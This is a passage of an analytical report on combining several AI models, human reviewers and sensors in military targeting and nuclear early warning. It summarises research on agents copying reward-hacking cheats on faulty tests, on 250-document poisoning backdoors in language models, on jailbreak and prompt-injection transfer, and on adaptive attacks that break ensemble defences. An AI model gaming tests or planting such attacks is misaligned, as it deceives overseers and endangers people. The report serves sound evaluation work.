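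The best rule depends on how much harm each error does. Compared with using one detector, requiring both alarms removes 990 false alarms per 100,000 readings but raises the chance of missing the attack by 4.75 percentage points. Accepting either alarm has the opposite effect, by the same amounts. The base should therefore accept either alarm if missing an attack is worse than about 21,000 false alarms, and require both if it is not. It can also use a different rule for each action. One alarm might justify sending people to a shelter, because doing so needlessly does little harm, while firing back at the wrong target could start a war.

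Some hospitals use a one-warning rule in this way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists and a model read each scan separately. If the model's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. The study found that this worked better than the usual two readers, and a false warning led only to some discussion.

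All the figures in the table assume independence. Suppose instead that the detectors' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same flocks of birds set off both. The joint false-alarm rate is then

0.01² + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.505 per cent

The base gets about 505 joint false alarms per 100,000 readings instead of 10, and the share of joint alarms that are genuine falls from 8 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives 109 joint false alarms. When errors are rare, independent detectors almost never make them together, so a small correlation can account for nearly all the joint errors. A buyer of warning systems therefore needs much stronger evidence of independence than a buyer of models that are wrong a quarter of the time.

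### Disagreement as a warning

Referring disagreements to a person makes sense only if models disagree more often when one of them is wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this with seven small open language models. One model answered a question, and a second calculated the probability that it would have written each word of the answer. The surprise score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02 have a geometric mean of 0.2, which gives a score of 1/0.2 = 5. A score of 1 would mean that the second model gave every word a probability of 1.

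They then measured how often a wrong answer scored higher than a right one, where chance is 0.5. On a broad test of knowledge, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. The second model helped most where the first was confidently wrong. In one pairing, the first model's uncertainty was no better than chance, but the second model's surprise scored 0.90. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* also reports that models disagree more on wrong answers when one model keeps giving the same answer.

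A score of 0.73 still leaves most errors unflagged. If the surprise scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of right answers would catch about a third of the wrong ones. Using the first model's own uncertainty instead would catch about a sixth. But the first model's uncertainty was sometimes the better guide. On questions about a supplied text, one small Llama model's uncertainty scored 0.81, while the surprise of the Qwen model checking it scored 0.69. An air force would need to test the signal on its own task before relying on it.

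### Why agreement proves less than it seems to

Suppose half the vehicles in view are military, and two models each mislabel 10 per cent of both kinds. A single "military" label is right 90 per cent of the time. If the models' errors are independent, two matching labels are right 98.8 per cent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, two matching labels are right only 94 per cent of the time, so agreement from the second model cuts the chance of error by less than half.

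Gorbett and colleagues give a simple measure of how many errors a second model exposes:

coverage = 1 − (rate at which both are wrong / error rate of the better model)

For the classifiers they trained on models' internal signals, coverage averaged about 40 per cent. The second classifier therefore agreed with about 60 per cent of the better one's mistakes, so no disagreement would have flagged them for review. They also examined claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. On three sets of harder questions, between 8 and 37 per cent of those claims were false, compared with less than 3 per cent on a set of simple factual statements. Agreement is thus most reliable on easy questions, where an officer least needs a second opinion. Even the nine-judge panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven.

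Their method can find some shared errors without an answer key. A tester asks both models whether a lorry is military and, separately, whether it is civilian. If both models say yes to both questions, each has certainly given one wrong answer. On the harder questions, this check proved that at least 2 to 11 per cent of the claims both models accepted were false. It cannot detect the error when both models say that a civilian lorry is military and not civilian, and a larger share of mistakes take this form in models trained to be consistent.

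Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector of shared errors on both models' internal signals. Using only the better model's signals worked just as well, and more accurate classifiers of truth worked better still. This favours spending money on a better checker over looking for patterns in how two weak ones agree.

### Models that see one another's answers

Models can lose their independence after delivery if they are shown one another's answers. Suppose three models that label vehicles are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. The second and third are shown the first one's label, copy it 80 per cent of the time and otherwise label the vehicle independently. Each model is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, so testing each one alone would not reveal the copying. But all three are wrong together on 6.7 per cent of vehicles, compared with 0.1 per cent if they were independent, and their majority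 is wrong on 9.7 per cent instead of 2.8 per cent.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how strongly AI agents follow one another. Agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade writing code to trick the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests.

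Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, 4 per cent cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94 per cent did so when it held an accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat helped only somewhat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted. Among warned agents, 20 per cent cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was recorded as accepted.

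These rates probably overstate how easily wrong answers would spread among models that label vehicles. The cheat let agents pass a test they could not otherwise pass, so they may sometimes have copied it more because it worked than because they deferred to other agents. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models could therefore stop some behaviour from spreading, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

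Agents can also fail as a team because each leaves a problem to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible with the data provided. The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model.

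With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. Team members were less likely than the single agent to test the finished software on patient records, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it missed sick patients. Across all models, the single agent's lead averaged 24 points, but it fell to 4 after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and attempted a repair.

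Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller and diffused responsibility explained less of it.

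The agents in this study divided up a job rather than answering the same question separately, so the finding applies only partly to a panel of models. It is more relevant to targeting software in which one model finds vehicles, another labels them and a third estimates harm to civilians. Each might do its own part correctly but leave a doubtful lorry for the next model to check. For a panel, Vaid's results suggest the simple precaution of recording every model's answer before any model has access to another's.

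### People who accept wrong advice

A person usually reads the models' answers and makes the final decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make that person a weak safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3 and 45.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

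Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Without AI, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. After software wrongly marked aneurysms, they did so in only 7 of 30. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The study had only nine readers, so it can't show that experts are immune, and the mammogram experiment suggests that they are not.

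*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the few experiments with future officers. The researchers asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. The estimated rates rise to 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when the many trials with correct advice are excluded.

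Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and familiarity with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52, but adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and no lives were at stake. They responded sensibly to information about the adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often when told that it had been extensively tested.

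People also reject good advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified correctly. Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who already had the right answer and had no need to change it.

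In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and in about two-thirds of those trials the advice was correct. Breaking the advice into parts and explaining it raised the share of trials in which people relied on it appropriately from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. The gain came from people following the advice more often, and they did not become better at telling good advice from bad.

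Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If a group of models reduces errors, the officer may therefore become less likely to catch those that remain. Time pressure adds to the problem. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people with 10 seconds.

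### Advice from several models at once

Showing people several models' answers could help them notice errors or put more pressure on them to agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested both possibilities with 348 people. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They then saw advice from one, three or five small models, each right 70 per cent of the time, and could change their prediction.

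Advice from three models was better than advice from one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64 to 68 per cent. Five models were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five models split three to two, reading their advice did not make people more accurate, and some people said the conflicting advice confused them. Tsuchiya and Baba also cite earlier research in which a simple average or vote usually beat people's own choices among several pieces of advice. An officer with five conflicting reports may therefore do worse than a fixed rule for combining them.

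Unanimous panels had the opposite effect. When participants on the income task started with the right answer but saw all three models give the wrong one, they kept their own answer only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when only two models were wrong. Participants were also more likely to follow a correct panel when it was unanimous, so the pressure to agree did not lower overall accuracy. It would lower accuracy if the models were often wrong together, which is when a person's independent judgment would be most useful.

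A larger panel also makes it easier to find support for a mistake. Suppose an officer has wrongly decided that a lorry is military and looks for a model that gives the same answer. If each model independently mislabels 10 per cent of vehicles, a single model will match the officer's answer 10 per cent of the time. At least one of three will match it 27 per cent of the time, and at least one of nine 61 per cent. *What's the Difference?* reports that people become more confident when advice matches their own view, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that they examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they share its conclusion. Choosing the models and the rule before the case arises, and recording every answer, would make it harder to select a model for its answer.

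Using several models might also make it less clear who is responsible. Tsuchiya and Baba found little sign of this. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants' agreement that the AI was responsible for the outcome averaged between about 1 and 1.7 and did not differ significantly with the number of models. But the participants were paid volunteers working alone on harmless predictions. In a headquarters, the officer, the analyst and the suppliers could each reasonably expect someone else to catch an error. Kahn and colleagues add that commanders might write procedures that tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Errors that followed would then be caused by the procedures, and blaming the last person to act would miss that.

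### A trial in which people and a model did better

The strongest evidence that a person and a model can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a model scored each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each low-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan.

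Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that the radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. Doctors later diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

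The 6.7-point gain in detection should be interpreted carefully. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer that appeared between screenings. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Early treatment may have helped many of those women, but some of the cancers might never have harmed them. Still, the AI group did at least as well on every main measure, with much less work.

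The trial supports premise 3 in a form that needs only one learned model. It used the model to direct the radiologists' attention, and a radiologist still read every scan. An air force could copy this rule but would lack the conditions that helped it work. All the scans came from one type of machine in one country, the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and no adversary was trying to make tumours look like healthy tissue. A positive result led to more tests, which could correct a mistake before treatment. About three in ten of the women recalled had cancer, so radiologists saw real cases regularly, unlike someone watching for an attack that comes once in 100,000 readings.

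The researchers could also find out which women had cancer by following them for two years. Such follow-up matters because distribution shift affects even screening models. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation of Google's system at 12 sites, where the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the system needed a new threshold. The clinics could change the threshold without risk to patients because the system was not yet influencing anyone's care. If an opponent changed its camouflage, an air force would have to notice the shift, collect newly labelled images and reset its models while already using them to choose targets.

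## Whether one attack works on every model

The errors described so far happen mostly by chance, as when a vehicle is standing in snow. An opponent can instead search for pictures that every model gets wrong. Suppose three vehicle models each mislabel 10 per cent of pictures and their errors are independent, so all three are wrong on 1 picture in 1,000. That error rate is low if the pictures arrive at random. But an opponent who can try 3,000 random paint patterns on a copy of the system has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that fools all three, and can then paint it on every tank.

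Six independent models would all be wrong on one picture in a million, so the same search would take about 3 million tries. Extra models help a lot against an attacker who guesses blindly. But an attacker with a copy of a learned model can calculate which small changes to a picture will move the model's score most, and changes that fool one model sometimes fool others.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

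*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that a model gets wrong even though it is close to one the model gets right. Researchers usually cap how much each pixel may change, often at 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see. An attack transfers if an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Transfer helps an opponent who cannot get a copy of the air force's models, because the opponent can develop attacks on public ones.

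An early explanation, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a vehicle model's score is roughly a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and a barely visible change to each pixel moves the score by 0.001. Together the changes move it by 10, enough to turn a near-certain "military" into a near-certain "civilian". If a second model has learned similar weights, the same changes push its score the same way. For a small alteration aimed at model A,

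change in B's score ≈ size of alteration × B's sensitivity × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the directions in which the two models are most sensitive. At 0 degrees the attack transfers fully, and at 90 degrees it does nothing to B.

Even an angle of 90 degrees gives limited protection against an attacker who has copies of both models. An alteration aimed halfway between the two directions moves each score 71 per cent (cos 45°) as far as an alteration of the same size aimed at that model alone. If k equally sensitive models have directions at right angles to one another, an alteration √k times as large is enough to fool them all, so fooling nine models takes a change only three times as large. This is a simplification, because real models are not weighted sums, but it shows that low transfer between models doesn't rule out a successful attack on the whole group.

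Separately trained models may have similar sensitive directions because they learn the same faint patterns. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a model assigned them to the wrong class, then trained a new model on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new model classified unaltered pictures much better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that help predict the class, although people don't notice them. An attacker can fake such a pattern and fool every model that relies on it.

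*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways. A network often represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. In small test networks, attacks transferred 98 per cent of the time when the training data led the networks to arrange their features alike, and 5 per cent of the time when it did not. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) adds that attacks on a model's raw input can transfer, but attacks on its internal signals usually don't, because two models may give the same answers with different internal arrangements.

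### How often attacks transfer

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured which differences between models reduce transfer. They trained 60 detectors of faked face images, combining six designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fakes. Examples made on one detector fooled another 7 per cent of the time on average with one attack method, and 20 per cent with a second. Under the first method, sharing a design added 22 percentage points. Under the second, the largest effects came from sharing pretraining, which added 21 points, and sharing training data, which added 19. A buyer who varies only the design, or only the data, is therefore better protected against some attacks than others.

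The averages understate how vulnerable the detectors are, because an attacker can practise on many stand-ins. When Mamede and colleagues excluded stand-ins that shared the target's design or its full set of training fakes, 64 per cent of the fakes had at least one altered version that fooled the target. But each fake had between 60 and 80 altered versions, and a real attacker would not know beforehand which would work. A system that limits repeated attempts could keep the success rate well below 64 per cent.

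The most common way to harden a single model is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Hardening several models this way may leave them with the same weak points. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that hardened models rely on similar features, so attacks made on them are more likely to work on other models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case, in software that cleans a picture before a model classifies it. An ordinary attack got past eight such cleaners 5 to 33 per cent of the time, while an attack prepared on a ninth cleaner got past them 58 to 96 per cent of the time. All the cleaners passed the picture to the same classifier, so the result may not apply to fully separate systems.

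Attacks transferred much less often between ordinary image classifiers in the same study. When pixels could change by up to 4 levels, the best method for making attacks transfer fooled three other designs 14 per cent of the time on average, rising to 72 per cent with changes of up to 16 levels. Whether a group of models looks diverse can thus depend on the cap on pixel changes.

Attacks on language models also transfer only partly between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that attacks tuned on one family of models largely fail on others, and *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that attacks transfer more within families than across them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that even models trained the same way have partly different weak points.

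### Ensembles as a defence

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) states the hope for ensembles as a version of Condorcet's jury theorem. In this version, a majority vote of many models is very hard to fool if an attack fools each model independently and less than half the time. Those conditions could hold for an attack made for one model and tried on the others, but not for an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of that defence.

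He and colleagues made adaptive attacks on three combined defences. One defence combined three detectors of adversarial examples that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any detector flagged it. The attack still succeeded. The average alteration it needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18 on a standard measure of distance, but people still could not see the change. Examples made to evade one of the detectors evaded the other two only 18 and 21 per cent of the time, so a tester who looked only at transfer from that detector would have thought the combination much stronger than it was.

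Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to make three networks differ by training them together and rewarding them for spreading their leftover probability over different wrong answers. Given a picture of a dog, all three should give "dog" the highest probability, but one might put the rest on "cat" and another on "lorry". An attacker would then find it harder to push them all towards the same mistake. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the group classified 48.4 per cent of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 23.4 per cent for three networks trained in the usual way. It was also slightly more accurate on normal pictures.

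In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then tested the same trained networks under the same cap. Larger steps in the search cut accuracy from 48 to 26 per cent, and a longer search cut it to 10. Repeated attempts and a different kind of search cut it to zero. The original attacks had mostly stopped too soon. The team also broke two other ensembles, one based on error-correcting codes and one on networks that store numbers with different precision. In all, they weakened 13 recent defences, most of which had already undergone some adaptive testing.

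In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a new kind of ensemble in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. A single network receives the picture at several resolutions, makes a prediction at several of its internal layers, and combines the predictions with a rule meant to stop any one from dominating. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), adaptive attacks removed most of the reported gain in robustness. The network's random alterations and combining rule had made its scores fluctuate so much that standard attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

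The table gives the share of attacked pictures that each ensemble got right. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten.

| Ensemble | Pictures | Largest pixel change | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for diversity | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 levels | 48% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57% | under 5% |
| Different precision | CIFAR-10 | 25 levels, re-tested at 8 | 13.5% | 1.5% |
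| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 72% (62% for the public version) | 11% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 48% | 14% |

The re-tests can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues first reported that accuracy under attack fell almost to zero, but their program had let the changes to each image build up over successive rounds. Fort's *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) showed that these changes could reach 20 times the cap. The table uses the corrected figures. Fort's preliminary test of a stronger version found accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100. Some successful attacks also changed what people saw. A lecture audience, given a few labels to choose from, took an altered image of a house for a road, so it is debatable whether a model that makes the same mistake has failed.

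Even so, the evidence favours one hardened model over an ordinary ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described their 72 per cent as comparable with the top three models on the standard CIFAR-10 ranking. Zhang and colleagues note that, of the defences supported only by testing, adversarial training is the only one that has not been broken. Some ensembles do add protection. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) reports that an improved version of the error-correcting design withstood adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles did, and that adversarial training improved it further. Researchers still propose new ensembles, such as *E-SMAD* (2026), but the earlier results are a good reason to wait for outside tests.

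### Safeguards around language models

Companies often put several safeguards around a language model, such as a filter on incoming requests and a second model that looks for harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on two older open models to see whether the same harmful requests got past different ones. For every pair of safeguards, the requests that got through overlapped about as much as they did between two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory of hard cases would predict.

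Testing the safeguards one at a time also overstated how well they work together. On the main model, the best of six safeguards let 65 per cent of attacks through on its own. Judging by their separate results, all six together should have let through 47 per cent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all six at once, 57 per cent got through, which is less than half of the expected improvement over the best single safeguard.

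The seventh safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests, provided most of the protection. It let through 3 per cent of one kind of attack but 19 per cent of another, although the second made far fewer attempts. With all seven safeguards in place, the system also refused 83 per cent of a set of harmless requests, up from 8 per cent with none. Even the safeguards that added little security made the system much less useful.

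### Poisoned training data

An opponent can also attack a model before anyone uses it by planting misleading examples in its training data, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned model may have a backdoor, meaning it works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. For example, an opponent might add pictures of tanks with a certain roof marking to a public collection and label them "civilian". Tests on ordinary held-out images would probably miss the backdoor, because hardly any of them show the marking.

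In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) gave language models a backdoor by planting only about 250 documents in their training data, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that a subtler fault would be as easy to plant. But it suggests that a larger training set gives little protection by itself.

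A second supplier helps if its data come from a different source. Its model will label the marked tank "military", and the disagreement may help an analyst find the backdoor. If both suppliers used the same public collection, both models may label the tank "civilian", and the officer gets no warning. Even if the collections are separate, an opponent who knows about both can poison both.

Suppliers that collect their training data separately can still share a poisoned source, such as a base model or a labelling firm. Buyers need to check for shared sources again after each update, because a supplier that retrains on pictures from the field is using data that the opponent has partly chosen.

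### Monoculture and extra ways in

Computer security had a similar debate. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Bace and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk, because most of the world's computers shared flaws and a single attack could spread through them all. In January of that year, the Slammer worm had within ten minutes infected more than 90 per cent of the machines vulnerable to it, according to Moore and colleagues' *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). Geer and colleagues wanted governments to encourage a mix of systems, so that one attack would leave many computers working.

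The usual objection to using several systems is that they give an attacker more ways in, because each supplier brings its own staff, software updates and network connections. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into any one supplier, independently of the others.

| Suppliers | At least one broken into | All broken into |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |

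Both sides are right about part of this table. If an air force divides its drones equally among the suppliers' models, it loses control of a tenth of them on average in every row, but with three suppliers it almost never loses them all. If every supplier holds secret target lists and one break-in is enough to expose them, exposure is nearly three times as likely with three suppliers as with one. Using several suppliers may also make each system easier to break into, because the same security staff have more software to check. If that raised the chance of breaking into each of three suppliers to 15 per cent, the chance of at least one break-in would be 39 per cent.

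Geer and colleagues wrote about many computers doing separate jobs. Several models advising on one decision are a different case, because an attack on one model may affect every decision.

### What the attacker has to fool

The earlier calculations compared combining rules for errors that arise by chance. With an opponent, it is more useful to count how many models the opponent has to control or fool to get the result it wants. It might want to hide its own tanks, or to provoke a strike on a civilian lorry and blame the air force for it.

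| When the air force treats a vehicle as military | To provoke a strike on a lorry | To hide a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two models says so | Fool one | Fool both |
| Both of two models say so | Fool both | Fool one |
| Two of three models say so | Fool two | Fool two |

If any one model can trigger a strike, an opponent can cause a false strike by fooling whichever model is easiest to fool. Adding a weak third model therefore makes the system less safe, however good the other two are. If all the models must agree, the opponent can instead block a strike by fooling one model or cutting its connection. The air force could let the remaining models decide whenever one is offline, but then an opponent that controls one of two models can disconnect the other and decide alone.

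A majority vote avoids both extremes if it counts labels rather than averaging scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that one badly fooled model can outweigh the rest in an average. Suppose a positive score means "military", and three models give a lorry −2, −2 and +10. The average is +2, so the system labels the lorry military even though two of the three scores are negative. The middle score, −2, gives the right label, and the attacker would have to fool a second model to change that label.

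Having an analyst review cases where the models disagree can expose an opponent that has fooled only one of them. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), attacks aimed at one of four text classifiers made the others disagree with it strongly, and classifiers from different families showed no clear advantage over those from the same family. This disagreement may disappear if the attacker aims at all four. An opponent could also exhaust the analysts with hundreds of harmless disagreements before trying to hide a real tank.

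### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the testers know exactly how the system works and attack the finished version, including its combining rule. Secrecy may slow a real opponent, but one leak or one captured drone can end it. If developers change the system after the test, the testers have to start again. The difference between the reported and re-tested figures suggests that the people who built the defence are poor judges of when to stop attacking it.

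Testers should use several kinds of attack and count the system as fooled on a picture if any of them succeeds. Suppose three attacks each fool the system on 20 per cent of pictures, and never on the same ones. Their average success rate is 20 per cent, but an opponent who can use all three will succeed on 60 per cent.

They also need evidence that the attacks are strong enough. One check is to alter the system so that every test picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then see whether the attack finds it. When Zhang and colleagues ran this check on the original test of Ensemble everything everywhere, the attack passed only 60 per cent of the time. A separate program should then confirm that each altered picture stays within the cap. This would have caught the mistake in Zhang and colleagues' first version.

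Testers should run the same attacks on the group, its best member, and a single hardened model that cost as much as the whole group. Otherwise, they can't show that diversity was worth the money. They should also report how often the group fails or refuses to answer when nobody is attacking it.

Finally, the test attacks should match what the opponent can do. Most of these experiments changed pixels in a stored image, whereas an army has to change the scene in front of a camera. That is harder in some ways, because the change has to work from many angles and in changing light. But an army has no reason to keep its changes invisible. It can cover a tank with netting or build a plywood decoy, and either may still fool a model that passes every test in which pixel changes are capped at 8 brightness levels.

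## Separate sensors and separate records in early warning and targeting

A plywood tank may fool every model that works from photographs, but it has no warm engine, so a heat camera can expose it. The data each model receives can therefore matter more than the number of models. Nuclear early warning has relied on this principle for decades.

### Two ways to detect a missile

The United States requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates, a rule called dual phenomenology. The first is an infrared satellite, which detects a rocket's hot exhaust soon after launch but loses the missile when the engines stop, usually within about five minutes. The second is ground radar, which bounces radio pulses off the missile or its warheads in flight.

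Radar usually detects a missile later than a satellite does, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile at first. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and h is the missile's height, a radar can detect the missile only within a distance along the ground of

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

with the angle in radians. At a height of 200 kilometres, roughly where the engines stop, d is about 1,600 kilometres. At 1,000 kilometres it is about 3,400. A missile from another continent may start 10,000 kilometres away and take half an hour to arrive, so a country that waits for its radars gives up several minutes.

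In return it gets a second sensor that gives false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can look like rocket exhaust to a satellite, but it produces no radar echo. Radars have trouble with debris, interference and distant objects. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon, which has no exhaust for a satellite to detect. Engineers can therefore use physics to explain why the two sensors should rarely be wrong at the same time. Someone who buys two models that read the same photograph has no such explanation and can only test whether they make the same mistakes.

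Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking a warning with two different kinds of sensor, does not help when the rocket is real but harmless. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. An infrared satellite with a clear view would have confirmed the launch. The crews needed the advance notice that Norway had sent, but it never reached them.

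### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a missile.

On 3 June 1980, displays at two other American command posts showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was replacing 0s with 2s in the missile count. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again checked the sensors, which had detected nothing.

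On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarms. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction before a second sensor could confirm or rule out the attack, partly because he doubted that a real first strike would consist of only five missiles. Soviet radars then detected no missiles.

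Only the 1983 alarm began in a sensor. In 1979 and 1980 the fault was in the equipment between the sensors and the people, where a single error could make it look as if several sensors agreed. Officers caught both errors because they could still get each sensor's readings separately. A country that sends data from two excellent sensors through one computer to one screen would lose much of that protection.

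### One verdict or two

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. A simple version gives each reading a ratio: how many times likelier the reading is if a missile is coming than if none is. If the sensors' errors are independent, the fused ratio is the product of the two:

fused ratio = infrared ratio × radar ratio

Suppose a fused system gives an alarm when this product reaches 400. Another system keeps the verdicts separate and requires each sensor to reach 100 by itself.

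| Readings | Infrared ratio | Radar ratio | Fused ratio | Sensors that reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint signs from both | 25 | 20 | 500 | Neither |
| Strong infrared, blank radar | 100,000 | 1/200 | 500 | Infrared only |
| Clear signs from both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Both |

Fusion has an advantage when both sensors pick up faint signs, because it raises an alarm and separate verdicts do not. If the ratios are correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other rule misses fewer missiles at the same rate of false alarms.

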